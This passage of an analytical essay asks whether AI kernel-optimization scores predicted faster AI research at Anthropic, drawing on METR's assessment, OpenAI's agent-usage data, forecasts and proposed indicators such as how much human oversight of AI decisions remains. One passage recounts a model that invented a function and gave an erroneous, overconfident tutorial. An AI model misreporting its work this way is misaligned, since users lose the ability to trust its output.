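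The two sides may also mean different things by "due to AI". Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the extra compute because the company would have had less use for the chips without AI. That is a reasonable way to estimate how much slower research would have been if AI hadn't improved, but a poor way to predict what would happen if a government limited research compute. In this example, such a limit would cut the pace from 2 to 1.46 even with the same AI systems.

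Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, or getting more capability from the same amount of computation, has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates have typically been too high. This supports METR's view that larger training runs didn't cause the acceleration. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports Tadepalli's view that experiments need a lot of it.

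Kaplan also published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Training models to do well on benchmark-like tasks doesn't affect this loss, so it avoids one weakness of the capability index. But it also excludes everything models gain from reinforcement learning, including most of their skill at writing kernels.

### Anthropic's threshold

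Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling of the pace, which Anthropic discussed in an August report. METR reviewed that discussion in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its main assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It also thought that the August report had understated the acceleration.

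Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and concluded from the assessment and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling of the pace of research due to AI. The statement is therefore a forecast by the people with the best access to the data, and doesn't confirm that the doubling had already happened.

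Anthropic has begun to publish figures that could help outsiders judge such forecasts. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its compute. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, according to which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Extrapolating a share this way assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which is doubtful if AI took over the easily checked work first.

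### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more detail about everyday use. Its September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in its research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI measured running time, not output. In eight hours, an agent can produce work that would take a person ten minutes or a month.

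Use is also very uneven. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. "Researcher" here includes anyone in the research organization, such as infrastructure engineers and project managers.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. It had risen along with the use of agents, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a lot, so, as with Anthropic's acceleration, it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these counts, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

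OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by stage of research. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. Fewer researchers came to several teams' office hours for technical help, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. That fraction probably understates AI's role in planning, because a decision can take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

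Between January and July, agents succeeded at a growing share of the tasks researchers gave them, though often with help. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In November, OpenAI published a second post titled *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, based on that post's figures, that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

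They are much less reliable than that figure may suggest. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with internal data implies that OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks as short as about 12 minutes. For Google, whose data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the figure is about 9 minutes. Naam compares these figures with 26.7 hours for the best models of September, as extrapolated from benchmarks. An agent that does half of the long tasks can still save a lot of labor, as long as someone can tell with little effort which half it got right.

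Google's figures measure how well its models do tasks, not how much faster its research has become. They suggest that OpenAI isn't the only company with a gap between benchmarks and daily work, but they can't be used to check METR's estimate for Anthropic.

### The missing figure for performance engineering

None of these sources measures performance engineering's contribution separately. METR's 80% combines everything AI does for research, and OpenAI's categories split performance work between writing code and running experiments. Even a precise answer to Tadepalli's question wouldn't isolate it. If AI writes a kernel that lets the same chips run 1.3 times as many experiments, the company gains as much as it would from buying 30% more chips. Counting chips would miss this gain, and counting experiments would mix it with the effects of new hardware and faster coding.

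Another reason Kaplan's figures leave out performance engineering is that it mostly reduces the time operations take, not their number. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations on H100 chips with a peak rate of 990 trillion a second. The run takes about 70 million GPU-hours at 40% of the peak rate and 56 million at 50%. The faster code saves a fifth of the chip time, but the run still counts as 10^26 operations. If Anthropic's models improved mainly because each operation achieved more, then faster kernels contributed mostly indirectly, by making experiments cheaper.

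The closest thing to a separate figure for performance engineering comes from OpenAI's November data. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, where much performance engineering happens. This is not what we would expect if performance engineering were an early target for automation.

The comparison is imperfect because complex inference work involves much more than speed, and checking a training run may be short and simple. OpenAI has also said that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the company's production kernels. That can be consistent with the comparison if agents do well on a kernel when they have a reference program and a timer, but struggle with the larger system around it. If so, their success with kernels doesn't yet extend to all of performance engineering, let alone the rest of AI research.

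## Whether optimization scores have predicted wider automation

By late 2026 people could begin to check whether success at performance engineering predicts the automation of AI research. In November 2025 a Claude model first passed Anthropic's threshold for eight hours of human work on a kernel. A year later METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason. Anyone who had treated the kernel score as an early warning would have been right, though possibly by luck.

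### What a leading indicator has to do

To be a leading indicator of wider automation, optimization scores have to rise before it happens, ideally early enough for someone to act. They have to keep rising as it approaches, or they can't show how close it is. They also have to rise mainly when wider automation is coming, because scores that rise regardless give no warning.

Some invented numbers show how much the last requirement matters. Suppose people think that AI has a 20% chance of automating most AI research within two years. If that is going to happen, models will almost certainly pass a kernel test first, say with 99% probability. If it isn't, they may still pass with 80% probability, because kernels are so easy to practise on. Then

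chance after a pass = (0.2 × 0.99) ÷ (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 24%

Passing the test raises the chance of wider automation only from 20% to 24%, while failing it would lower the chance to about 1%. With these numbers, the test is good for ruling out wider automation, which is what Anthropic built its tests for, but poor at warning of it. If models had only a 10% chance of passing when no wider automation was coming, a pass would instead raise the chance of wider automation to 71%.

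Most of the disagreement about kernels is about that 80% figure. Wei's and Karpathy's arguments about verifiability imply a high figure, since they expect models to get good at kernels whether or not they get good at the rest of research.

### The order of events

| Date | Optimization scores | AI research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | – | faster growth begins, by METR's later estimate |
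| November 2025 | best kernel passes the 8-hour mark | – |
| February 2026 | best kernel passes the 40-hour mark, with an experimental scaffold | staff start using Mythos Preview |
| April 2026 | best kernel passes the 40-hour mark with the standard scaffold | Anthropic says AI has less than doubled its pace and denies crossing its threshold |
| July 2026 | best kernel is 12% faster than April's | models may already have crossed the threshold, METR later says |
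| September 2026 | Anthropic's new system card leaves out the tests | – |
| November 2026 | – | METR estimates that growth has been 1.9 times the old rate |

The kernel scores and METR's trend moved more or less together, since the trend began rising faster about a month before Claude Opus 4.5 passed the eight-hour mark. The kernel scores were published a year before METR's finding, but Anthropic publishes scores with each model, whereas METR needed about a year of data to measure the change in trend.

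Outsiders also see the scores late. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, and they used it for research for six weeks before the company published the model's scores on April 7.

The timing makes the kernel scores look like a better predictor of AI speeding up research than of faster progress from any cause. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in the faster progress of late 2025 and that AI mattered more later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project post, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) ran one version of their forecasting model assuming that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If that assumption is right, most of the AI-driven speedup came after the kernel score had passed the 40-hour mark.

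The best kernel score rose little between April and July, and Anthropic had stopped reporting it by September, so it was least informative in the months when AI was apparently speeding up research the most. The score for training code was also misleading, because it fell by 36% between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 even though Opus 4.8 was slightly ahead on Epoch AI's index of overall capability.

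### A common cause

Better general models could have raised both the kernel scores and the pace of progress. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted several kinds of trend line to four measures of capability. Progress had sped up on three of them: Epoch's overall index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for older models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

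The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

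Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards also improves kernel writing, so it would raise both kernel scores and the capability index that METR used even if AI gave researchers no help. METR had other evidence that AI was helping, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

Even if kernel scores and research ability share a common cause, the scores can predict research ability as long as the relationship between them stays the same. It may not, since a company can raise the scores by training its models specifically on kernels.

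One episode at one company is also weak evidence, because any measure that climbed steadily through 2025, including Anthropic's spending on compute, would appear to have predicted the acceleration. OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 is a partial second case. Models were still poor at writing kernels then, and few people think AI agents caused the acceleration. This slightly supports kernel scores as an indicator, because low scores coincided with little automation.

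A better test would compare models that are equal in overall capability but differ in kernel skill. If the models that write better kernels also helped researchers more, kernel scores would help predict a model's usefulness to researchers beyond what the general index predicts.

### Reasons to expect a connection

Speeding up a kernel and improving a training recipe both involve repeatedly changing something, measuring the result, and keeping the change if it helped. If most AI progress is incremental work of this kind, as Anthropic argues, a model that is good at it could do much of the research.

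METR's interviews at Anthropic provide some support. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, which put people off some experiments, and that with AI's help they now test many more. In this case, faster coding changed which experiments people ran, a benefit that the simple formulas for time saved omit. Another researcher, though, thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup.

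In the outside test on an unpublished machine-learning task, Mythos Preview found four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The training-code score rose by about half between the same two models, from 34 to 51.9 as first published. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to reach the insights that Mythos Preview found. But the testers' task was unusually easy to verify, which may be why both results rose together.

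### Reasons to doubt it

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview missed the fifth insight partly because it ran short of time and partly because it judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, didn't test its hypotheses enough and drew overconfident conclusions. A kernel test would hardly reveal these weaknesses, because the checker evaluates and tests the model's ideas.

The same system card describes a failure on a task close to performance engineering. A user asked a version of the model for a tutorial on adapting GPU optimizations to another kind of chip. The model read the kernel's source code but didn't check which method the company's production models used, so the tutorial's main point was irrelevant. The user asked for fact-checking twice and still found errors. A further check found four more, including a function the model had invented. The model could make the test kernel 399 times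 as fast, but there the timer and the reference program would have exposed such mistakes, whereas only the user was checking the tutorial.

Scores also stop being informative once they are high, as happened with Anthropic's tests. Harder tests can fix this for a while, but each one starts a new series of scores, so forecasters lose the long record they need.

The last stage of automation may be the hardest to forecast. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that AI could do nearly all the tasks in AI research while one task, such as setting the overall direction, still held up progress. Automating that task could speed up research dramatically but hardly change the measures of automation. By Amdahl's law, automating 99% of the work instead of 98% doubles the maximum speedup from 50x to 100x, but raises the share automated by only one percentage point.

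Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether such a task is slowing the company down. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Anthropic's judgment about narrow abilities

In April, Anthropic thought it unlikely by default that relatively narrow abilities could dramatically speed up its research, because so much talent and compute already goes into improving its models. Doubling the pace would require either AI that could replace at least many of its senior researchers and engineers or extreme specialized abilities in core areas of AI research. Anthropic expected that its staff would easily notice such specialized abilities.

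By this argument, a kernel score of 399 is no reason to expect a doubling. Anthropic's main evidence was its staff's everyday experience of using Mythos Preview. The company admitted that this was hard to show to outsiders when the model did so well on every formal test.

METR made a related complaint that Anthropic's February risk report missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR's November findings look much like that possibility. Growth had nearly doubled, yet Bot Mutiny reports that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, with researchers describing only "signs of life".

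So Anthropic seems to have left out a third route to dramatic acceleration, in which AI helps with almost everything researchers do but replaces few of them. Its judgment about narrow abilities has held up better. In the earlier example, with a 10% staff share and 30% more effective compute, fully automating performance engineering raised the pace of research by at most about 24%. METR's central figures imply that AI raised Anthropic's growth by about 72%. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but faster kernels probably account for only a small part of the acceleration.

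### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters expected less than METR found. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. The finding didn't surprise Mowshowitz, but he was surprised that so many others hadn't expected it, since people inside the companies had been openly giving the same warning.

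Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold speedup in progress from METR's estimates. The AI Futures Project had published a forecast less than three months before METR's assessment, and even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large by November. Lifland and colleagues had not firmly concluded why their model was wrong.

METR's estimate is too uncertain to prove these forecasts wrong, since METR wouldn't be surprised if growth had risen only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. METR's estimate that includes other developers' models would put AI's contribution at 1.32, just above that range.

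Anthropic came closer, though it had access to its own data. Brinsa reports that in the private version of its August risk report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. In the public version, it said only that the figure was below two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

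Anthropic also argued in April that even an AI-driven speedup in its recent progress would be little evidence about Mythos Preview, because any help from AI up to that point had come from older models. Greenblatt called this reasoning backwards in Redwood Research's April post, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more. Anthropic's interviews with its researchers were better support for its caution, since the researchers credited the gains to human work. METR's later view of late 2025 is at least partly consistent with the researchers' account.

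Optimization scores don't seem to have helped any of these forecasters. Greenblatt's April estimate of how much AI was helping researchers appeared in a post about the system card that reported the 399-fold speedup, but it doesn't seem to rely on that result. When Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts in November, they listed five simple ways of predicting when AI could replace a company's human researchers. These start from inputs such as models' research taste, staff estimates of their own productivity and Anthropic's data on the share of tasks it has automated, but none starts from an optimization score. They give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

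### Other indicators

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what the effects are. They regard benchmarks as leading indicators that are hard to turn into predictions, because a rising score shows that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. Many of their other measures are lagging indicators. The ratings below are rough judgments and include two additional kinds of score for comparison.

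| Indicator | Moves early? | Keeps moving? | What else could change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and training-code scores | yes | no, unless the tests get harder | training on similar tasks |
| Overall capability index | somewhat | yes, while hard benchmarks last | larger models, training on similar tasks |
| Picking the better of two research ideas | probably | yes | ideas that resemble the training data |
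| How researchers spend their time | no | yes | new company priorities |
| Compute used by internal agents | somewhat | yes | wasteful use, cheaper chips |
| Share of decisions left to people | no | yes | careless approval |

How staff spend their time comes closest to measuring the share of work that only people can do. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to classify what researchers have on their screens. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing agents and checking their work would be strong evidence of automation, though the software would not record ideas people have away from their desks. Adding a category for making code faster would supply the figure that the models of research speedup lack.

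Asking staff how much AI helps them is easier but much less reliable. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) calculates a similar number in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so for better algorithms alone to double overall progress, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that, or roughly four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labor needed today might be about tenfold.

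In Tadepalli's argument, by contrast, doubling progress requires only a twofold uplift if compute for experiments also doubles. The same doubling of progress could therefore correspond to a researcher uplift of anywhere from twofold to tenfold, and a poll result of 12 isn't enough to determine which is right.

The number of researchers a company employs could be a misleading measure of how close it is to automating research. Chan and colleagues expect researchers to become more valuable before full automation, because each one gets more done with AI, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it stopped needing them.

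Compute allocation is harder to misread if it is broken down by use. If a company's own agents use a growing share of its chips relative to its customers, AI is probably doing more of the research. Total compute spending is a much weaker sign. A company that spends $600 million on compute and $400 million on staff and other costs has a compute share of 60%. If it doubles its compute spending just to train a larger model, the share rises to 75% without any automation. Companies also guard these figures closely. Partway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

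Tests of less clearly specified work look more promising for early warning. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. This task tests some of the judgment that kernel writing doesn't require, and a program can still score the predictions once someone has tried both ideas. With 400 pairs, guessing would score 50% on average with a standard error of 2.5 points, so even modest skill would be detectable. The pairs would have to come from experiments that finished after the model was trained. But choosing between two ideas is easier than thinking of a good one, and benchmark results don't fully capture an idea's value.

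The share of decisions left to people is the measure most directly related to research judgment. Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey whenever a company approves a major training run or divides up its compute, asking whether AI proposed the options and whether people adopted its recommendation largely unchanged. They also propose listing which actions AI may take without human approval. But staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and human approval can become a formality. These measures would probably change late, since companies are unlikely to let AI make such decisions until they trust it with smaller ones.

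Companies would have to collect most of this data themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that some might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest having outside groups corroborate the results and letting companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence. Confidential reporting would help officials, but independent forecasters would still have to rely mostly on published scores.
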